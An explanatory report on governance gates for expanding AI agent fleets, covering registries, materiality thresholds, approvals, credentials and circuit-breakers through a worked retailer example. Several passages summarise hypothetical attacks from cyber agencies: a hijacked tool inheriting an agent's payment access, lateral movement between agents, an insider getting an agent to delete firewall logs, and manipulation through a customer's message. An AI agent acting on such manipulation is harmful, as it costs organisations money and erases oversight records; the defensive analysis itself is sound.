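# Governance gates for expanding AI agent deployments: registries, readiness certification, materiality thresholds and circuit-breakers

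## AI agents, their expansion, and the gate that controls it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, with limited human direction. Companies and public bodies run agents that answer customers, write software, search internal records and make payments. An organisation that runs a few agents soon has to decide how many more to run and how much more to let them do. An expansion is any change that lets agents do more, such as more agents, more volume, new tools or data, higher limits, less human review or a more capable model.

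A governance gate is a decision point that an expansion cannot pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body approves it. Software operations, product development and banking have long used such gates. The use of gates for AI agents is recent and still incomplete.

### What an agent does

There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Definitions usually include some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds the property that matters most for control: a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number during the task.

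When a customer tells an online retailer's refund agent that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent fetches the order, compares it with the returns policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, then instructs the payment system to return $45 and replies to the customer. A conventional program could do much of this, but it would follow a sequence that a programmer had fixed in advance. The agent may handle the next cracked kettle differently, so passing a test once does not establish how it will behave later. The agent's tools determine what it can do, so without the connection to the payment system, the same model could only recommend a refund.

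### A retailer that wants ten times as many agents

Suppose this invented retailer runs 20 refund agents. Each issues 20 refunds an hour around the clock, averaging $60 each, and the payment system rejects any refund above $100. The retailer now wants 200 agents.

| | Today | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 200 |
| Refunds an hour | 400 | 4,000 |
| Refunds a day | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Value a day, at $60 each | $576,000 | $5.76 million |
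| Most that could leave in an hour, at $100 each | $40,000 | $400,000 |

The proposal adds no new product and keeps the same model, instructions, limit and returns policy, so a single refund is no riskier than before. But the total risk grows with the number of refunds. If one refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, that happens about once a day now and would happen nearly ten times a day after the expansion. Checking every refund, at two minutes each, would require 14 people on duty at any moment today and 134 after the expansion. Worse, all 200 agents would share one model and one set of instructions, so a mistake in either could make them all go wrong at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The last row of the table roughly estimates the cost of such a failure for each hour it goes unnoticed, assuming the agents keep to their normal speed.

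A first deployment and an expansion therefore call for different evidence. Before launch, the retailer has only test results. Before an expansion, it has months of real refunds, which are far better evidence, but a record from 20 agents cannot show how 200 will strain the payment system or the people who handle complaints. A good record, the usual basis for requesting more agents, also makes people less careful. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) warned in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) of the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past.

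### Growth without a launch

IMDA separates two things that determine what an agent can do. Its action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Both terms describe a single agent, so a full list of expansions has to include number and volume too. The retailer could do any of the following:

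- Run more agents. Some systems also create sub-agents for parts of a task, so the number can rise without anybody having decided that it should.
- Raise the volume. At 40 refunds an hour each, the existing 20 agents would pay out twice as much.
- Open new tools or data. An agent that can also change the bank account on a customer's profile can do harm that no refund limit caps.
- Lift the limit. At $500 instead of $100, the most that 20 agents could pay out in an hour goes from $40,000 to $200,000.
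- Reduce human review, for instance by dropping a rule that staff confirm every refund above $80. In IMDA's scale of human involvement, a person approves every action at one end and merely observes at the other.
- Change the model, or have the supplier change it. Every agent then behaves differently from the same moment, and a model that is better on average may still fail in new places.

The effects of different kinds of changes multiply. If the retailer doubles the number of agents, their speed and the refund limit, the hourly maximum rises from $40,000 to $320,000. Customer service might ask for the extra agents, the IT department might double the speed limit and finance might double the refund limit. Each might have a good reason but consider only its own change, so nobody would have approved the eightfold increase.

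Permissions can also outgrow their original purpose without anyone noticing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks those permissions only at the first deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive access and approves payments without setting off an alarm. In a second scenario, an attacker enters through a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. These are illustrations, not incident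 reports, but they show why a decision about permissions that was sound at launch can become outdated when the agent's setting changes.

### What the gate decides and what it leaves alone

The gate is separate from the runtime check, which software performs each time an agent proposes an action. Kaptein and colleagues formalise this check as a policy with four inputs: the agent's identity, its actions so far on the task, its proposed next action, and the state of the organisation. The policy returns a probability that the proposed action would break a rule. Earlier actions matter because steps that are each permitted can together break a rule. For example, reading a database is harmless on its own, but sending an external email straight afterwards may leak data.

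At the retailer, a runtime check would decide whether one customer's $85 refund may go out. The gate decides whether 200 agents should be proposing refunds at all. Every refund could pass its own check while the total exceeded what the finance department had agreed to carry. The check and the gate overlap somewhat, because Kaptein and colleagues want a single engine to keep expected violations across the whole fleet within a bound, and that engine could presumably also enforce a daily cap on refunds. Someone still has to choose the bound, and choose it again when the fleet grows tenfold. The Kaptein paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

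The consultancy Bain argues that most companies' existing AI controls are documents and meetings, which do not scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. This is a decisive objection to having a committee review actions. It is a weaker objection to having a committee review expansions, because a company changes its fleet far less often than the fleet acts. Even then, the platform that runs the agents has to enforce the committee's decision in code, as Bain recommends. If the retailer's approvers allow 50 agents, the payment system should reject the fifty-first.

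Capability thresholds are a separate control, used by the laboratories that build models. Such a threshold is a level of ability, for example at breaking into computer systems, at which the laboratory applies stronger safeguards before it releases the model. It concerns what a model could do for anyone who uses it. The retailer can have problems far below that level, because a model with no dangerous skill can still refund the wrong people 4,000 times an hour. Both kinds of control apply when a laboratory releases a stronger model and the retailer wants to move its agents onto it. They also both apply inside the laboratories, which run their own agents and had to halt some of that work in 2026.

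### The parts, in the order in which they act

The agent registry is the organisation's record of every agent it runs, with its owner, purpose, model, permissions and approved scope. The materiality threshold determines which expansions are important enough to need approval at the gate, and smaller changes go through ordinary review. For a change above the threshold, the approvers look for a readiness certificate, a dated statement that a given agent configuration has met stated criteria for a given scope of use.

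Once the expansion is live, investigators can use the audit trail, a protected record, to reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. Escalation passes a decision or an alarm from an agent or monitor to a person with authority to act on it. A circuit-breaker halts or restricts agents when a measured condition is met, and keeps them halted until restart conditions hold.

In the retailer's case, the registry would list 20 agents with a $100 limit, and a tenfold increase would exceed almost any sensible threshold. The certificate for 20 agents would not cover 200, so the retailer would need new evidence before it could ask for approval. Much of that evidence would come from the audit trail already running for the first 20.

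### Where the idea comes from

The closest precedent for the gate is change control in software operations, where someone other than the author reviews each change to a running system and the team prepares a way to reverse it before the change is made. Staged product approval adds the requirement that a product do well enough at each stage before it moves from trial to limited release to general sale. Bank model risk management adds an inventory and independent validation. Banks list the models they use to make decisions, have people other than the builders validate them, and review them again when a model or its use changes in an important way.

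Singapore's financial regulator has applied the banking approach to AI. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes the regulator's handbook for financial firms, which covers AI inventories, assessments of how material each risk is, and controls throughout a system's life. The regulator issued the accompanying guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect in phases from October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

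Staged approval is also used for AI agents. IMDA reports that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 for its own employees only, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a way to connect to approved tool servers. The second phase extends the agents to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. Each step adds users or tools, and GovTech had time to prepare the controls for each step before taking it.

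Guidance written specifically for agents covers the six parts unevenly:

| Part | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | IMDA | Bain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Trusted registry; no access for unlisted agents | Central catalogue of identities and permissions | Central registry, including pilots |
| Audit trail | Unified logs that agents cannot write to | Logs that nobody can delete | Tamperproof trail that a non-engineer can follow |
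| Escalation | Agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people | Alerts graded by priority | Human confirmation for high-stakes actions |
| Certificate | None; repeated evaluation | None; testing before deployment | None; continuous evaluation |
| Threshold for expansions | None; evaluation guides when to widen scope | In words only: model updates and autonomy changes are "material" | None; more autonomy only on demonstrated performance |
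| Circuit-breaker | Automatic cuts in permissions | Temporary halts until a person reviews | Circuit-breakers and a tested kill switch |

All three documents cover monitoring and stopping agents well, but they give little detail on the threshold that would trigger a review or the certificate that would prove an agent is ready. IMDA comes closest, advising that material changes may require a full governance review, but it does not quantify "material", and compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. None of the three is a standard for the whole gate. A standards body may be preparing one or have one in force for a particular industry, though the six cyber agencies wrote in May 2026 of the "immaturity of relevant standards" for agents.

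Their interim advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than many companies will like. A single refund of up to $100 may count as low-risk, but refunds totalling $5.76 million a day probably do not.

### How many firms are expanding

The growth is mostly in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The figures come from McKinsey's online survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Because respondents were describing their own organisations and McKinsey sells advice on AI, the figures are better evidence of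 the direction of change than of the exact level of adoption.

Most of this scaling is still narrow. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that it is most common in IT, where only 12 percent of all respondents reported it. A firm that counts as scaling may have agents at work in one department and could still expand them to nine or ten others.

The data on governance are much weaker. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful users of AI were much more likely than others to be taking steps against unauthorised or unintended actions, but they don't report what share of firms keep an agent registry or require approval for expansions. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 75 percent of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. This result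 measures leaders' priorities, so it doesn't show how many of them could say which agents they currently run or who approved the last expansion.

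## How the gate reaches a decision, and what it costs

Approvers at a gate can approve a request, approve it with limits, defer it or refuse it. Organisations can borrow most of the procedure from government rules on AI and from change control in software. The retailer's request for 200 refund agents shows how the steps fit together.

### From request to decision

The customer-service department wants the agents, so it writes the request. It describes the change in numbers that somebody can check later, including how many agents will run, how fast and with what refund limit. The approvers couldn't hold the department to a request for "wider use of refund agents". The department attaches its evidence, mainly test results and the record of the first 20 agents, along with a plan for going back to 20 if things go wrong.

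Somebody outside the department then checks the mandatory conditions, which are all yes-or-no questions. Does every agent have a named owner? Can staff stop all the agents at once, and have they tried it? If any answer is no, the request goes back before anyone assesses its merits.

The approvers next judge the residual risk, the risk that remains when the controls work as intended. For example, a faulty instruction could make every agent pay the wrong customers overnight, with nobody noticing until the morning shift arrives eight hours later.

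| Agents | Most lost in one hour | Most lost in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| 50 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| 200 | $400,000 | $3.2 million |

If the finance department has agreed to risk no more than $1 million in a single failure, the retailer can run at most 62 agents. To run 200, it would have to be able to stop them within two and a half hours.

The approvers allow 50 agents now and will consider the other 150 once an overnight alarm works. Refusing the request would waste a sound plan, and deferring all of it would hold back agents that the retailer can already run. Deferral suits a request that lacks specific evidence, which the approvers should name and set a date for. They should refuse a request if no realistic evidence or limit would make it acceptable.

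The approval lasts 90 days. Unless the approvers renew it, the number then falls back to 20. The end date requires the department to return with fresh evidence, so the review doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem and reopening the question. A forgotten renewal could cut off customers, so the system should warn the department weeks before the approval expires.

The department may think the approvers were too cautious and dispute the rejection. One unofficial, open-source set of promotion gates for AI agents at financial firms sends such disputes to the next-level approver, who has two days to deal with them. That works if the senior approver reads the first approvers' reasons and the extra agents stay off in the meantime. The appeal should not cover mandatory conditions, such as having a tested stop control. A senior manager can reasonably weigh a risk differently, but the control would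 still be untested after the appeal.

### Why essential conditions need their own check

It is tempting to replace all this with a score. Suppose the retailer set a pass mark of 75 and scored the request as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Score out of 100 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of refunds | 30% | 95 | 28.5 |
| Customer satisfaction | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Savings | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Data security | 15% | 90 | 13.5 |
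| Ability to stop all agents | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 80 |

The request passes even though nobody can stop the agents. A criterion with a weight of 15 percent can lower the score by at most 15 points, so a request that does well elsewhere can fail it completely and still pass if the pass mark is 85 or lower. Raising the weights solves this for only a few criteria. With a pass mark of 75, a criterion would need more than 25 percent of the total weight for complete failure on it to block a request, and at most three criteria can have that much.

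The open-source gates avoid this by setting separate conditions. An agent leaves testing only if it passes at least 95 percent of its tests and has no open defect of critical or high severity. In the sample record, an agent passes 147 of 150 tests, but a single critical defect would still have held it back. However, the gates also permit conditional approval, and one sample condition is "Complete bias testing within 7 days". Completed bias testing is supposed to be a requirement for higher-risk agents, but it isn't really mandatory if a team can finish it after passing the gate.

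Nobody should be able to waive the conditions that let the organisation detect or undo a mistaken approval. For the retailer, these would include a working way to stop the agents, a log of what they do and a refund limit that the payment system enforces. The approvers can trade off most other conditions. They might accept a slightly higher error rate in exchange for a $50 refund limit, or slower handling of complaints in exchange for fewer agents.

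Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets seven minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system that rules on claims for federal benefits, for example, is presumed to qualify. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public.

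An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must recertify every waiver each year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency publishes a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows.

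So any of the seven practices can be waived. The first ground is sensible, because a rigid rule can be dangerous. Vought gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once, where waiting for a person's approval could cause harm. The second ground is much looser, because almost any department could call a delay an unacceptable impediment. The retailer's customer-service staff would surely do so in the weeks after Christmas. The retailer could allow waivers on the second ground for the conditions it is prepared to trade off, but not for the ability to stop its agents.

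Vought also exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must track these pilots centrally, let people opt in or out where possible and still apply the practices where practicable. Vought gives no figure for "limited", so a company copying the exemption should set a maximum size and an end date. Otherwise, a successful pilot could grow into a full deployment without ever meeting the minimum practices.

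### Who should decide

The customer-service department should not approve its own request, because it would enjoy the shorter queues and lower costs while finance carried the losses and other staff handled many of the complaints. But the department knows the agents best, and outsiders may misjudge them. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is Google Cloud's research programme on how teams build and run software.

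DORA recommends peer review, in which a colleague checks each change while the team is still working on it. Such review satisfies the common regulatory rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. It suits code, because a colleague loses little by reporting a bug, but it suits an expansion less well because the whole team may want the extra agents.

Vought separates the review from the decision. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system examines the impact assessment and sends comments to the official who signs to accept the risk. Vought encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the results of the work, at the lowest appropriate level. That official understands the work and must answer for a failure, but may also be the person who most wants the system, and the benefits of approval usually appear sooner than the harm. The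 chief AI officer has a similar conflict, because the role includes both a duty to promote AI across the agency and the power to waive its safeguards. Publishing the waivers only partly offsets this conflict.

The open-source gates rely on several signatures instead. A higher-risk agent that deals with customers cannot go live without approval from its business owner, the compliance and legal departments, and a change advisory board (a panel that reviews planned changes to live systems). The drawback is that each approver may assume that another has studied the difficult part.

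The retailer would do better to have one person decide and several people check. Security and compliance staff would confirm the mandatory conditions, an independent reviewer would write down any objections, and the finance director would sign, because finance bears the loss.

### Enforcing the decision

The retailer needs more than a policy document to stop an engineer from starting a fifty-first agent, so it controls credentials, the digital keys that the payment system requires before it accepts an instruction. Once the finance director signs the approval, the software that issues credentials creates 50, ties each to one agent, sets them all to expire when the approval does, and rejects any request for another.

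The payment system also needs a quota, here 1,000 refunds an hour, because otherwise the department could run its 50 agents faster. The engineers who run the agents must not be able to issue credentials or raise the quota, and no two agents should share a credential. DORA gives a simple software example of the same idea, an automatic check that blocks any change that would push computing or storage costs past a set threshold, even when a colleague has approved it.

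Vought gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document the minimum practices, and requires them to safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. This duty is stricter than advice to improve over time, but it still depends on each agency finding its own breaches and acting on them, whereas withholding credentials works even when nobody is monitoring.

They have a gap when an agent uses an employee's login. Computer-use agents, as IMDA describes them, operate a computer and browser much as a person does and need no specially built connection to other systems. If a manager ran one under her own login, the payment system would record its refunds as hers, so the retailer would have to limit refunds from staff accounts too. A person who spends two minutes on each refund can make 30 in an hour, so an account that makes 200 in an hour is worth checking.

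### Checkpoints inside the agents' work

Singapore's framework concentrates instead on checkpoints at which a person must approve what an agent is about to do. It recommends them particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and IMDA's examples include deleting a database and making a payment above a preset amount. MDDI launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA revised it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

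Like the runtime check, these checkpoints apply to single actions, but every expansion creates more actions to check. Suppose staff must confirm refunds above $80, and one refund in 20 is that large. With 20 agents, staff would confirm 480 refunds a day, which would take 16 hours at two minutes each. With 200 agents, it would take 160 hours a day. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, so approvers should ask who will do the extra checking before they allow more agents.

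IMDA advises organisations assessing an agent's risk to consider its action-space, its autonomy and whether its actions are reversible, and these factors also suit a gate. The May revision added the complexity of the system and the use of third-party products. It also recommended tracking how often people override agents and how long they take to respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking the agent's work. An organisation could track the same measures for the people who approve its expansions.

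The revised framework has more than ten case studies, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Of these, GovTech's phased introduction of coding agents is the closest to a gate. IMDA placed Tencent's case among those on human accountability. Companies and agencies contributed these accounts of their own work, so the case studies are useful illustrations but weak evidence that the methods prevent failures.

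| | M-25-21 | Singapore's framework | Open-source gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Binding on US federal agencies | Voluntary guidance | Unofficial template |
| What needs approval | Each high-impact use | High-stakes or irreversible actions | Each of four moves from design to live use |
| Who approves | An accountable official, after independent review | A person the organisation assigns | Holders of named roles |
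| Check on the approvers | Public summaries of waivers | Regular audits of human oversight | Permanent record of each decision and its reasons |

Of the three, M-25-21 is the best model for waivers and the duty to stop, while the open-source gates are more specific about who must sign and by when. An organisation would need to add the automatic enforcement itself.

### Whether approvals prevent failures

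The main objection to gates is that they slow work down without making it safer. Most of the evidence for this comes from software teams. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents at organisations where an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a lighter process that team members clearly understood were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes and found no evidence that it was. The data instead supported the explanation that extra approvals slow down releases, so teams put more changes into each one, and the larger releases fail more often.

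These results have limits. Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) describe six years of work and data from over 31,000 professionals, but DORA created its approval measures for the 2019 edition, so the finding on approvals cannot draw on all of those people. Respondents also described their own organisations. DORA counts speed as part of performance, so any slow approval step lowers measured performance almost automatically. Causation may also run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after trouble with releases, so an approval board may be a sign of past failures.

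For *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed financial firms' records of more than a million changes made to live systems in 2019. About 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of those that firms classed as major, even though major changes generally received more scrutiny. Change advisory boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance.

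The high approval rate is less worrying than it looks, because even a board with perfect foresight would approve about 96 of every 100 major changes if fewer than four caused an incident. A year without any refusals is more worrying, though teams may withdraw or repair weak proposals before the board meets.

The FCA's other results give some support to both sides. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems, consistent with DORA's findings. But firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year also had proportionally fewer incidents than those with newer ones. The firms with stable arrangements may also be better run in other ways, so this does not prove that governance caused the difference. Still, the results give no reason to abolish approval, and they support expanding from 20 agents to 50 and then 100 rather than jumping straight to 200.

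DORA's findings apply only partly to agents. A team can often reverse a bad software change within minutes, while a retailer may never recover a refund paid to the wrong person. DORA also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and keeps a role for boards in trade-offs between speed and business risk. A tenfold expansion of agents that pay out money is such a trade-off. The evidence against sending every small adjustment to a board is much stronger than the evidence against having a board decide on large expansions.

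### When the work outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to approvals when AI increases the amount of work. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues can review before the team adds them to the product. The dataset contains 196,212 of these from 802 developers and covers January 2024 to April 2026.

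Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
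| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

On these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, so roughly nine times as many changes went without human review.

He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not a slower decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the lost reviews may never have caught much, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study covered a single company with generous AI budgets, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools.

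Expansion requests are far rarer than pull requests, so approvers can keep up with them for longer. The same problem could still arise if every department started requesting agents each week. Approvers would probably keep up by approving requests without comment, and the organisation's records would look as orderly as before. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity alongside output and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

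### Keeping the wait short

The retailer can estimate what delay costs. Suppose an agent saves 25 cents on each refund compared with a member of staff. Holding back 150 agents leaves 72,000 refunds a day to staff, which costs an extra $18,000 a day but cuts the worst overnight loss from $3.2 million to $800,000. On average, the hold saves money only if such a failure would otherwise happen more often than once in 133 days, and the retailer may well expect it to be rarer. It still has a reason to wait, because it has decided it cannot afford to lose more than $1 million at once. The $18,000 works like an insurance premium, which the retailer pays for every day that the reviewers are slow or the alarm is unfinished.

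Approving whole classes of change in advance would remove many of these waits. Vought tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with similar risks. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. The retailer's approvers could give staff standing permission to replace a broken agent with an identical one or reword an agent's messages to customers. Each class needs written limits and an end date, because many small changes can add up to a large expansion.

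Software can also do some of the checking, but it saves less work than one might hope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. The survey did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more AI-written code, although its correlations cannot establish cause. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found no such increase, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging.

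At the gate, software is most useful for checking the mandatory conditions, because each is either met or not. It can confirm that each agent has an owner, that the last stop test succeeded and that the payment system enforces the refund limit. The finance director still has to decide whether the retailer should risk $800,000 in one night.

Reviewers also need deadlines, and the gate needs a rule for missed ones. The open-source gates allow two to ten business days for each stage, or 18 to 23 in total for a higher-risk agent that passes through all four. Once a review has taken twice its allotted time, the request goes to the head of AI governance. Automatic approval would let a department get its agents by waiting for a busy week, and automatic refusal would let reviewers block a request without giving a reason.

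The second half of the objection is that people will run agents secretly to avoid the gate. This is harder to test because hidden agents are not counted. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for AI tools without limits, so its developers had little reason to hide them. However, the FCA found that some firms rely heavily on emergency changes, which skip or speed up some of the usual checks. These made up between 3 and 5 percent of all changes, but almost 20 percent at some firms. The FCA links them to old technology, and many were surely real emergencies, but a retailer whose "urgent" expansions kept increasing should suspect that its ordinary procedure is too slow. DORA advises making the normal process quick and reliable enough to handle emergencies as well.

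Staff have a practical reason to use the gate if it controls credentials, because an unapproved agent cannot get its own access to the payment system. This incentive doesn't apply to an agent that only reads documents and drafts text under an employee's login, since it needs no credentials of its own.

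## The agent registry

The agent registry records how many agents the retailer has, what each one may do, who answers for it and how to stop it. The approvers need these facts, and most other parts of the gate depend on the registry. Without a count, for example, nobody can tell whether the retailer is running more than the 50 refund agents approved.

### What an entry holds

The entry for a single refund agent might look like this:

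| Field | Example | Later decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | refund-017, with its own key | Whether the payment system accepts its instructions |
| Owner | A named customer-service manager | Who receives its alarms and answers for its mistakes |
| Purpose | Refund damaged or missing goods | Whether a new task counts as an expansion |
| Model version | Exact release of the model and of its instructions | Whether an update has outdated the certificate |
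| Tools and permissions | Read orders, send refunds, write to customers | What kinds of harm the approvers must consider |
| Approved scope | One of 50 agents, domestic orders, 90 days | Whether a change needs fresh approval |
| Limits | $100 a refund, 20 refunds an hour | How large the loss before halt could be |
| Dependencies | Uses fraud scores from another agent | What else to stop or retest after a failure |
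| Certificate status | Valid for 50 agents | Whether a request can go to the approvers |
| Means of stopping | Cancel its key; payments engineer on call | How a circuit-breaker halts it |

The limits should be numbers so that software can add them up. Fifty entries like this one give a combined maximum of $100,000 an hour. Before doubling the refund limit, finance would also see in the shared record that other departments had already doubled the number of agents and their speed.

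For 50 near-identical agents, the retailer can describe the shared configuration once, including its model, tools and limits, and keep a short record of each running copy beneath it. Staff then change the model version in one place but can still stop a single copy.

Dependencies are probably the hardest field to keep accurate, because they often arise without anyone planning them. In the procurement example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, other agents came to rely on one agent's output over time, so nobody could have listed those dependencies at launch. The retailer would have to update this field from records of which agents call which.

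It is also hard to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but don't resolve it. The retailer could start with very few permissions and remove any that an agent hasn't used for 90 days. Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines after it gains new tools. When someone adds a tool, a reviewer should therefore check the whole entry, not only the new line.

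### What Singapore asks financial firms to record

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their AI. Under its final guidelines, the inventory should include details such as the approved modes of use, the training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Firms should have it ready by 7 October 2027.

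The consultation draft of November 2025 had a fuller list of fields, which Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* gives as purpose, scope, model type, data used, dependencies, lifecycle stage, risk rating, validation status, roles and links to documents. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* reports that in December 2024, after reviewing practices at selected banks, MAS already wanted banks to have systems and processes to ensure that their inventories were complete.

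These fields cover much of what a gate needs, but neither account of the inventory mentions an identity for each agent, a numerical limit or a means of stopping the agent. This is probably because the inventory lists AI systems and models rather than individual agents. A bank could accurately describe its refund system in one entry whether it ran 20 agents or 200, and an approver reading that entry would not notice the expansion. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, and that would be a good time to add the missing fields.

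### Why each agent needs its own identity

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise developers to give every agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. At the retailer, this could work as follows:

1. The platform that starts refund-017 creates a pair of keys. The software around the model holds the private key, because an attacker might trick the model into revealing it. The registry stores the matching public key beside the agent's approved role.
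2. When the agent wants to send a refund, its software proves that it holds the private key. The payment system proves its own identity in return.
3. An authorisation service checks the registry and issues a token, a short-lived pass that names the agent and what it may do.
4. The payment system checks the token, sends the refund and logs the agent's identity.

Organisations can build most of an agent registry from existing standards. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software; OAuth, which governs tokens; and SCIM, which can create, update and revoke identities across many systems. In a later post based on public comments, NIST observed that many of the security problems with agent identities have been problems in identity management for decades.

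Booth and colleagues raise new questions about what information an agent's identity must include and whether that information should stay fixed or change with the task. Their request for comments drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. One possible answer is the retailer's two-level record, which gives the configuration a fixed identity and each running copy a temporary one.

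Without separate identities, the retailer would struggle to trace a fault. Suppose one of its 50 agents spends a day paying the wrong customers. If the agent has its own identity, staff can check its 480 refunds in 16 hours, at two minutes each. If all 50 share an account, the payment log shows 24,000 refunds from one source, which would take 800 hours to check. Staff would also have to stop all 50 agents, because cancelling the shared key cuts them all off. Nor could the retailer enforce its cap on the number of agents, since the payment system wouldn't show whether 50 or 70 were using the account.

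The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal keys when organisations share them between agents, leave them unchanged or protect them poorly. Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour, so it may miss an intruder who uses a stolen key to act as a trusted agent.

When an agent acts on someone's request, that person's identity matters as well as the agent's. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives an agent broad access to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider's do not. Booth and colleagues propose linking each agent to the identity of the user it acts for. The payment system could then refuse a refund unless both the agent and the employee behind the request had permission to make it.

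Even a perfect identity system establishes only which agent acted and for whom, so if an attacker manipulates a genuine refund agent through a customer's message, the log entries will look legitimate.

### Counting the agents nobody registered

A registry with 110 entries may look complete to the people who maintain it. To find out whether it is, an organisation has to look for agents in places that don't depend on anyone having registered them:

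| Source | Agents it finds | Agents it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Those that contact an AI supplier from the company's network | Those that run on a software vendor's servers |
| Credentials | Those with their own accounts or keys | Those that use an employee's login |
| Spending | Those that run up bills for AI use | Those included in a software licence, or free |

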